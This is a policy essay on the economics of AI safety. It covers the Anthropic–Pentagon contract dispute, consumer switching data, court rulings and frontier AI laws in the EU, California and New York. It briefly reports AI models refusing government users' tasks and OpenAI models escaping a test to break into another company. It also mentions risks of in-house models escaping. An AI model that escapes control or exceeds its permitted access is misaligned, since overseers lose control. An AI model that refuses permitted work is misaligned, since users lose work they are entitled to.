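On March 2 OpenAI announced a contract amendment that prohibited deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. Words like "deliberate" still leave room for argument, but the amendment covered much of what Amodei had asked for on surveillance. OpenAI said it wanted to make its principles as clear as possible. By then it also faced a boycott, which may have influenced the change.

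### A weekend of deleted apps

On Saturday, February 28, US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 percent from the day before, according to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), an analysis by the market research firm Sensor Tower. Claude reached first place on Apple's US App Store the same day and stayed there through at least March 3. On March 2, it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

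A percentage change from one day to the next doesn't show how many people were involved. Suppose 100 million Americans have the ChatGPT app and 100,000 of them normally delete it each day. A 295 percent rise would bring daily deletions to 395,000, or about 0.4 percent of users. Sensor Tower put average daily uninstalls from February 28 to March 3 at three times the previous month's average. In this example, that would mean 800,000 extra deletions over the four days, or 0.8 percent of users.

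One-star reviews of the ChatGPT app rose 775 percent on Saturday, 100 percent on Sunday and 480 percent on Monday, when they passed 5,000. These increases started from a small base. Working backwards, the app had received only about 50 one-star reviews on Friday.

Sensor Tower compared the 295 percent rise in uninstalls with an average daily change of 9 percent over the previous month. Averages of daily percentage changes exaggerate growth. If uninstalls rise 50 percent one day and fall 33 percent the next, they end where they started, but the average daily change is about plus 8 percent. Steady growth of 9 percent a day would multiply uninstalls 13-fold in a month.

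Multiplying the daily changes together gives a better picture of the weekend. A dash means Sensor Tower gave no figure.

| United States | Friday | Saturday | Sunday | Combined change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | – | +107% |
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% | −6% |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% | +27% |
| ChatGPT daily users | – | −13% | −5% | −17% |
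| Claude in-app revenue | +28% | +25% | – | +60% |

Even the 17 percent fall in ChatGPT's daily users is misleading, because fewer people may use it at weekends. Visits to its website were 17 percent lower on Sunday than on the Monday used for comparison. Its US users were down only 2 percent from the previous week.

ChatGPT's mobile audience was also about 60 times as large as Claude's. If 1 percent of ChatGPT's users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by about 60 percent, with little effect on OpenAI.

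### Why people switched

The refusal made Anthropic's ethical claims easier to believe. Giving up a government contract under threat was a costly signal of the kind Spence described, so it raised k in the inequality. But it was evidence about Anthropic's conduct towards the military, not about whether Claude would give consumers more honest advice.

Switching was also easy. Both chatbots had free versions and paid plans at about $20 a month, so the monetary part of c was close to zero, and Anthropic had just released a tool for importing a user's history from other chatbots. Shoppers in the Fair Trade experiments likewise responded best to an ethical label when it cost them nothing extra.

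Some users had other reasons to leave ChatGPT. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reports that people calling for a boycott also cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political group supporting Trump. Opposition to Trump may have led as many people to leave as concern about weapons did.

Claude was already rising on the US App Store before the dispute, from 124th on January 28 to probably the twenties by February 22. Anthropic had advertised during the Super Bowl on February 8, mocking OpenAI's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. The dispute could still account for most of the extra downloads, because moving up a place near the top of the chart takes many more downloads than moving up a place lower down. Gemini's US downloads also rose 9 percent over the weekend of the dispute, although Google had no part in it, so some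 of the interest may have been in AI apps generally.

### Whether the shift lasted

Sensor Tower's figures stop on March 3, too early to show whether people came back to ChatGPT. In April the marketing professor Daniel McCarthy said that "millions" had moved towards Claude, but that OpenAI's active users were "basically flat" immediately afterwards because the publicity had attracted new people to AI assistants.

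His comment appears in *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum* (2026), in which the University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business announced a study he co-wrote. The study found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude had all grown, and that major model launches coincided with growth across the whole market. It put ChatGPT's share at about 79 percent, Gemini's at 12 percent and Claude's below 1 percent. But its data end in December 2025, two months before the dispute, so McCarthy's account of the boycott is an informed comment, not a finding of the study. A boycott may also affect rivals differently from a product launch.

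Anthropic's revenue grew quickly afterwards, but consumers who switched can account for very little of that growth. Even if five million people had switched and each had paid $20 a month, which is surely too generous an estimate, they would have brought in $300 million in the second quarter, about 4 percent of the $6.9 billion by which quarterly revenue grew. The company's coding assistant, Claude Code, was already earning more than $2.5 billion a year before the break, and its revenue had more than doubled since the start of 2026, as Analytics Insight reported.

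The gain in reputation may also have helped Anthropic keep staff. Before the break, Axios reported unease among Anthropic's engineers about working with the Pentagon. Some of them might have left if the company had accepted the military's terms.

### What the refusal cost

The Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, about one day of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic offered the military its models at nominal cost while the Pentagon moved off Claude. As of September, the Pentagon expected to finish moving all its classified AI work by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

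Anthropic could lose far more from the reaction of other customers. Many large companies do some military work, and in his announcement Hegseth told them to drop Anthropic altogether. One person quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business* said that excluding Anthropic from all these firms would have been "a death blow".

Anthropic replied that the law gave Hegseth no such power. Its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* told contractors that the label could affect only their use of Claude on Pentagon contracts. Yet Anthropic executives soon told a court that the government's actions could cut the company's 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, according to Republic World's *Anthropic Executives Say Pentagon Blacklisting Could Hit Billions in Sales, Harm Reputation*.

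Anthropic had reason to reassure its customers and to stress its losses in court, but both accounts can be true. A cautious contractor may avoid Claude altogether rather than have to prove which employees used it for which job. Nolan reports that in October the company was still warning investors that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection.

Nobody outside Anthropic can check how much business it lost, because its sales kept growing and the lost orders don't appear in its accounts. If it lost $3 billion, that would be about 9 percent of the $33.1 billion in revenue it reported for the first nine months of 2026, and ten times the generous estimate of the consumer gain above. Anthropic has also had to pay for two lawsuits, but even a $50 million legal bill would equal less than seven hours of its third-quarter revenue.

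### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had applied the supply-chain label under two laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. She found that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic", as ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports.

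Lin struck down one of the labels, along with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She saw no sign that officials really feared sabotage, since the Pentagon had continued to seek work with Anthropic after applying the label. In her view, the government broke the law by punishing Anthropic, but she wrote that the Pentagon was "free to select the AI vendor of its choice" (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). Anthropic had accepted this from the start.

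On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other label, which rests on a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. The majority thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the judges' concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during an operation.

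They had some evidence for this concern. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to the court's opinion, Claude had more than once refused tasks from government users. Anthropic had said that, to its knowledge, its two exceptions had not affected any mission. Claude may have refused those tasks for reasons unrelated to the exceptions, but an officer who needs the software to work will care little about why it refused.

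On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", as Vincent reported later that month. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by November 20. Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but Lin's ruling protects the rest of Anthropic's business with those contractors.

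### When the state is the buyer

For most buyers in the earlier cases, b was small or zero when a safeguard protected strangers. For the Pentagon, b was negative because the military wanted a model without Anthropic's limits. The more firmly the Pentagon believed that Anthropic would enforce those limits, the less attractive it found Claude.

The Pentagon could also buy from other developers. Before the break, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported an official's claim that one of three rival developers had already accepted use for "all lawful purposes" and that the other two were more flexible than Anthropic. The official had an interest in making Anthropic look isolated. Still, a buyer this large can offer its business to whichever developer asks for the fewest restrictions, which gives the others a reason to relax theirs.

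A government can also drive away a seller's other customers, which ordinary customers cannot do. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year, a fifth of it from companies that also work for the military. Refusing the government's terms costs it a $200 million contract. If a label then leads those companies to halve their spending with the developer, the loss grows to $2.2 billion. Lin's ruling reduces this threat, but it came six months after the announcement, and a smaller developer might have given in within a week.

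### Who should set the limits

Many people think Anthropic should not have set any limits on the military, because voters can vote out a president but not the head of an AI company. The appeals court's majority took a similar view, writing that the president and the secretary of war must balance the risks. If every supplier wrote its own rules of war, soldiers would have to work under rules that no public body had approved and that a company could change.

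The argument is stronger against Anthropic's limit on surveillance than against its limit on letting models choose targets, because how much surveillance a country should accept is a political question over which engineers have no special authority. Whether a model is reliable enough to choose targets is partly a technical question, which its developer is well placed to judge. A developer can refuse that use as unreliable without making military policy, just as a manufacturer can refuse to certify an engine for a certain use.

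Elected government also includes Congress, not only the president and his appointees. Amodei complained that Congress had not updated surveillance law for AI, and "any lawful use" lets the executive decide whatever the law does not address. Even a strong case for public control does not justify forcing a company to sell or punishing it for criticism. But a company's refusal seems a poor substitute for a law, because the Pentagon took only a few hours to announce a deal with another supplier.

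Anthropic's stricter terms lost it the Pentagon's business to OpenAI, which partly copied them. They also won Claude more users, though not enough to displace ChatGPT. The decisive variable was b, which was negative for the Pentagon and high enough for only a small minority of ChatGPT's users to leave.

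## Laws that bind every developer

The Pentagon could replace Anthropic within hours because nothing required other developers to refuse the terms Anthropic had refused. A minimum legal standard removes the cheapest unsafe option from the market, so the careful firm is no longer the only one paying for safety.

In the first section's example, the safer product sold for 24 and the cheaper one for 21. If a law requires the safeguard that costs 4, the rival has to buy it too, and both products sell for 24. The careful firm still pays for the safeguard but no longer loses customers because of it. This works even if buyers don't care about safety and nobody can trace the harm, which is why a ban on white phosphorus matches succeeded.

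### A floor under the market for lemons

A minimum standard can also help buyers who can't judge quality. Hayne Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) starts from Akerlof's problem and examines when such a standard, like a licence to practise medicine, leaves people better off.

In Akerlof's second example, quality runs evenly from 0 to 2, owners value a car at its quality, buyers value it half as much again, and no cars sell. Now suppose a law bans cars of quality below L. At a price p, the cars on offer range from L to p, so their average quality is (L + p)/2, and buyers will pay one and a half times that. The price settles where the two are equal:

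**p = 1.5 × (L + p)/2, so p = 3L**

Once L reaches two thirds, the price is 2 and even the owner of the best car will sell. With a higher floor, every legal car still sells, and the price rises further because the average car is better. In the table, the gain from a sale is the buyer's value minus the owner's.

| Lowest quality allowed | Price | Cars sold | Total gain per 100 cars | Gain to the owner of the best car |
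|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | – | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 1.20 | 40% | 16 | 0 (does not sell) |
| 0.67 | 2.00 | 67% | 44 | 0 |
| 1.20 | 2.40 | 40% | 32 | 0.40 |
| 1.50 | 2.63 | 25% | 22 | 0.63 |

A floor of 0.67 does the most good, but the owner of the best car would choose a much higher one. Leland similarly warned that an industry setting its own standard will probably set it too high, because shutting out competitors raises the price the remaining sellers can charge.

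Later work qualified the case for floors. Michael Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed that a floor may help or hurt, and concluded that hidden quality alone does not justify one. Leland accepted that certification might often do better than licensing, according to a summary on the blog Healthcare Economist. Certification leaves the cheap version on sale for people who want it, which is an advantage when only the buyer is at risk, but not when the cheap version harms other people.

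### Heinz and the 1906 food law

H. J. Heinz, an established ketchup maker, wanted the law to set a high minimum standard. By 1900 Americans could buy over 100 brands of ketchup, according to the National Archives' *Contaminated Ketchup*. Many canners made it from fermented tomato cores and skins, and added the preservative sodium benzoate because the bottles tended to explode. Heinz developed a version without benzoate by using ripe tomatoes, clean factories, and about twice as much salt, sugar and vinegar as its competitors, and it charged more than they did.

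Heinz supported the campaign for the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, which banned adulterated and mislabelled food. It also sided with Harvey Wiley, the government chemist who wanted benzoate removed from all food. On the public-interest reading, Heinz had shown that clean food was practical and helped protect people from canners who sold bad food.

*Ketchup*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, points to self-interest, because producers with better ingredients did not need benzoate and a ban would have hurt only their rivals. One Heinz advertisement told grocers to "get rid of any chemically preserved foods" before the government confiscated them, according to an article quoted by the blog Observational Epidemiology (2022). Rival makers formed their own lobby, told President Theodore Roosevelt that a ban would destroy the industry, and spread rumours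 that ketchup without preservatives exploded. Toulin (2019), in *Old Methods Not Up to New Ways*, treats such advertising as part of a wider fight over public opinion after the Act passed.

Heinz's biographer, Robert Alberts, thought both readings were right. He attributed Heinz's support to "idealism and noble purpose compounded with self-interest", in a passage reprinted in Mathew Ingram's *When Every Ketchup But One Went Extinct*.

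Motives matter less than whether a legal floor would have prevented real harm, and a ban on benzoate probably would not have. National Geographic notes that Wiley's critics accused him of exaggerating. In 1909 a board of scientists appointed under Roosevelt found small amounts harmless, and benzoate stayed legal as long as the label mentioned it. Heinz never got the ban it wanted. It won through advertising instead, and other makers copied its recipe. The 1906 Act's general rules against adulteration were much easier to defend, although Heinz gained from those too.

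### What the EU, California and New York require

Three laws now set rules for the developers of the most capable AI models. The laws identify these models partly by the number of calculations used in training. The threshold is 10²⁵ in the EU law and 10²⁶ in the American state laws.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest duties apply to | Models above 10²⁵ calculations, or chosen by the EU's AI Office | Developers of models above 10²⁶ with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as California |
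| Main duties | Test models, assess and reduce serious risks, secure the model, report incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish risk results before release, report incidents | Similar to California, plus disclosures to a new state office |
| Deadline for incidents | 2 to 15 days, under the code of practice | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger |
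| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Most of the comparison comes from CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. It cites May 2026 estimates that only three models were above the American line and about 15 more were between the two lines. Developers rarely publish these numbers, so the true counts are probably higher. The Act also has lighter rules for smaller models, covering technical documentation and copyright.

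New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, with fines of $10 million and $30 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the final version lowered those fines. Its definitions are also closer to California's, though a new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)).

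The EU's duties are broad, so developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. TechInformed reported that xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticised the rest for "overreach".

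Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). No Chinese developer is on the list of signatories. These companies still have to obey the Act, but must prove their compliance another way. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, which gives even a reluctant company a reason to sign.

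Enforcement has barely begun. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine their developers (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff that summer (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). In July, OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. A member of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. The Office has since opened separate channels for whistleblowers, the public and companies that build on others' models (Gao, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026).

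### Duties to publish and duties to be safe

SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage. They must then do what they described. The law doesn't set a level of risk at which a model can't be released, so a developer can limit what it has to do by promising little. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and the law allows such changes if the company publishes them with its reasons.

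In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. Under a law like this, a developer takes on more risk by making a precise promise than a vague one.

New York came closer to requiring models to be safe. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The final version instead requires large developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

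The EU's law goes further because it requires developers to reduce serious risks, and the AI Office can order changes or take a model off the market. But the code lets each signatory decide, within limits, which risks are acceptable. It also requires outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

Publishing requirements cost a large company little more than staff time, while outside tests and stronger security cost more. A month's delay, in the earlier example, would cost Anthropic $560 million in sales. California's maximum fine of $1 million is about eight minutes of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, so the fine alone would not make that delay worthwhile. An EU fine of 3 percent of the $33.1 billion that Anthropic took in over nine months would be about $1 billion. That would make the delay worthwhile if the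 company thought it had more than a 56 percent chance of being caught and fined in full. The EU may struggle to make that threat believable with its small evaluation unit, though losing the EU market would cost a company far more than a fine.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends publication as the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Publication also lets buyers compare safety frameworks and helps an injured person show a court that a company broke its own rules, so k and λ may both rise a little. But the earlier cases give little reason to expect most buyers to read the frameworks.

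### Why developers ask for regulation

A developer may ask for rules to stop rivals from undercutting it. It may also want one national law instead of several state laws, protection from lawsuits, or rules that its competitors find harder to meet.

In 2023 OpenAI called for governments to license the most powerful models. In June 2026 it proposed that Congress copy the main state laws into federal law and then stop states from passing their own, which it called "reverse federalism" (Institute for Security and Technology, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic supported SB 53, while several industry groups opposed it or wanted changes, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, complained that both states would put developers under "a regulatory microscope".

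Critics distrust AI companies that ask for regulation. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Compliance costs can favour large firms, since a $5 million programme that is trivial for Anthropic would ruin a start-up with $10 million in sales. But SB 53's heaviest duties start at $500 million in revenue, so they apply to Anthropic and its largest rivals, not to start-ups.

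Anthropic's support for SB 53 isn't strong evidence of self-sacrifice, because the company had already published the kind of framework the law requires. Support for a rule that would reduce its sales, such as a mandatory delay, would be stronger evidence.

Both sides have also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025. It campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI regulation. Investors in the biggest developers would be unlikely to spend this much to prevent strict rules if those rules clearly helped the companies.

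American AI laws seem more likely to have set minimum standards too low than too high, which was Leland's worry about standards set by an industry. CSIS finds that the strictest state bills failed, while those that resembled what companies already did became law. SB 53 and RAISE both lost a requirement for outside audits on their way to becoming law. Illinois kept an audit requirement in a law signed in July 2026, and Dunne (2026) describes that requirement as the only one of its kind in the United States.

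Even a law that sets a low standard can do some good. CSIS cites an index in which only three of seven leading developers reported serious testing for dangers such as biological or cyber attacks. A law requiring such tests would at least make the other four spend some money on them, and would make it harder for the first three to stop testing.

### Foreign sellers, open weights and models kept in-house

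The match treaty of 1906 needed an import ban to deal with manufacturers outside its reach, and AI laws face the same problem with foreign developers. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU. A developer with no European office may ignore a fine, but regulators can still reach the European businesses that use its models. A foreign developer can also keep its models out of the EU. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold a new model there, blaming an "unpredictable" regulatory environment. The main duties in California's AI law don't apply to developers with under $500 million in revenue, foreign or not, however capable their models are.

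Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so the law has to work before then. A regulator can still order a hosting company to remove the model, but a rule that binds only the original developer won't stop people who run altered copies themselves. SB 1047, an earlier California bill, covered some modified models and would have required a way to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, partly because it ignored small models that might be just as dangerous.

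Better training methods make that problem worse. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today will take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year, which is below the American threshold, and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after, which is close to the EU's. The AI Office can partly solve this by adding a smaller model to its list, but only after noticing that the model is dangerous.

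Models used only inside a company can also do harm, by escaping or by helping to build a more dangerous successor. The EU's Act mostly applies to models that a company puts on the market. SB 53 is stronger here because it counts risks from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", according to its text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks they have found from internal use, but the state depends on them to look for those risks. A strict rule on release alone could backfire if it led developers to keep their most dangerous models in-house and use them without outside checks.

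### Agreements between rivals

Even without a law, developers could try to agree to go slower, and the racing models suggest that a common pace might leave all of them better off. But American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell, and a joint delay is such a limit.

Good intentions are a weak defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding. The association argued that low bids led to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that a group of competitors can't decide for itself that competition is too dangerous. People who win a private antitrust case can collect three times their losses. If 20 million subscribers each lost $5 because an agreement between companies delayed a better model, and they won their case, the companies would owe $300 million.

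On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which now owns xAI's models. They alleged that public support from the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. The subscribers will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, because several executives can favour the same policy without one. Even a weak case can do harm if it leads company lawyers to advise against any talks about safety.

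Dario Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let developers discuss safety, while Sam Altman argued that safety work need not wait for one. Both may be right, because the legal risk depends on what the companies discuss. Companies can share a method for catching dangerous requests and still compete freely, but agreeing on a release date would restrict competition. A draft bill from June 2026 took the narrower approach and would extend a law that lets companies share data on cyber threats without antitrust liability, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

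A broad antitrust waiver might protect a cartel. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using an agreement to share pollution-control technology as cover for delaying it. The companies settled without admitting guilt. In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce published antitrust experts' answers on AI. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could describe which talks are safe, though that wouldn't stop private lawsuits. A law that sets the same pace for every developer avoids the problem, because companies that obey it aren't making an agreement with each other.

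### Congress after the midterm elections

The United States still has no federal law that sets safety rules for frontier models. The Trump administration has tried to discourage state laws, and its June 2026 executive order made government testing before release voluntary. That month Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft bill that would have overridden state laws for three years. In July they introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, with mandatory safety frameworks and independent checks. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safety, objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill would still override state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

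Pressure for a law then grew. In September, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) reported that senators from both parties, including Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, were working on a safety bill. In November the Democrats won control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. The newsletter Transformer judged that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly in the elections and that pro-safety groups had done well.

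On November 19 two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, introduce outside checks and impose civil penalties. It would also give the government emergency power to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning that states could pass stricter laws. The emergency power would resemble California's power over Cruise more closely than anything in the state AI laws does.

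The sponsors have yet to publish the bill, and Trump could veto it. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the veto threat to favour lighter rules, which Londono's employer, the libertarian Cato Institute, would prefer. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses, so a strict law would need many Republican votes. The main bargain may be that developers accept stronger federal rules in return for an end to state ones. But a weak federal law that overrode the states would block stricter state rules instead of setting Jacobs's floor.

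So far these laws have led more developers to copy the cheaper safety practices, such as publishing a framework, but have not displaced less careful models. The outcome still depends on c, because the laws don't require every developer to pay for the most expensive precautions.
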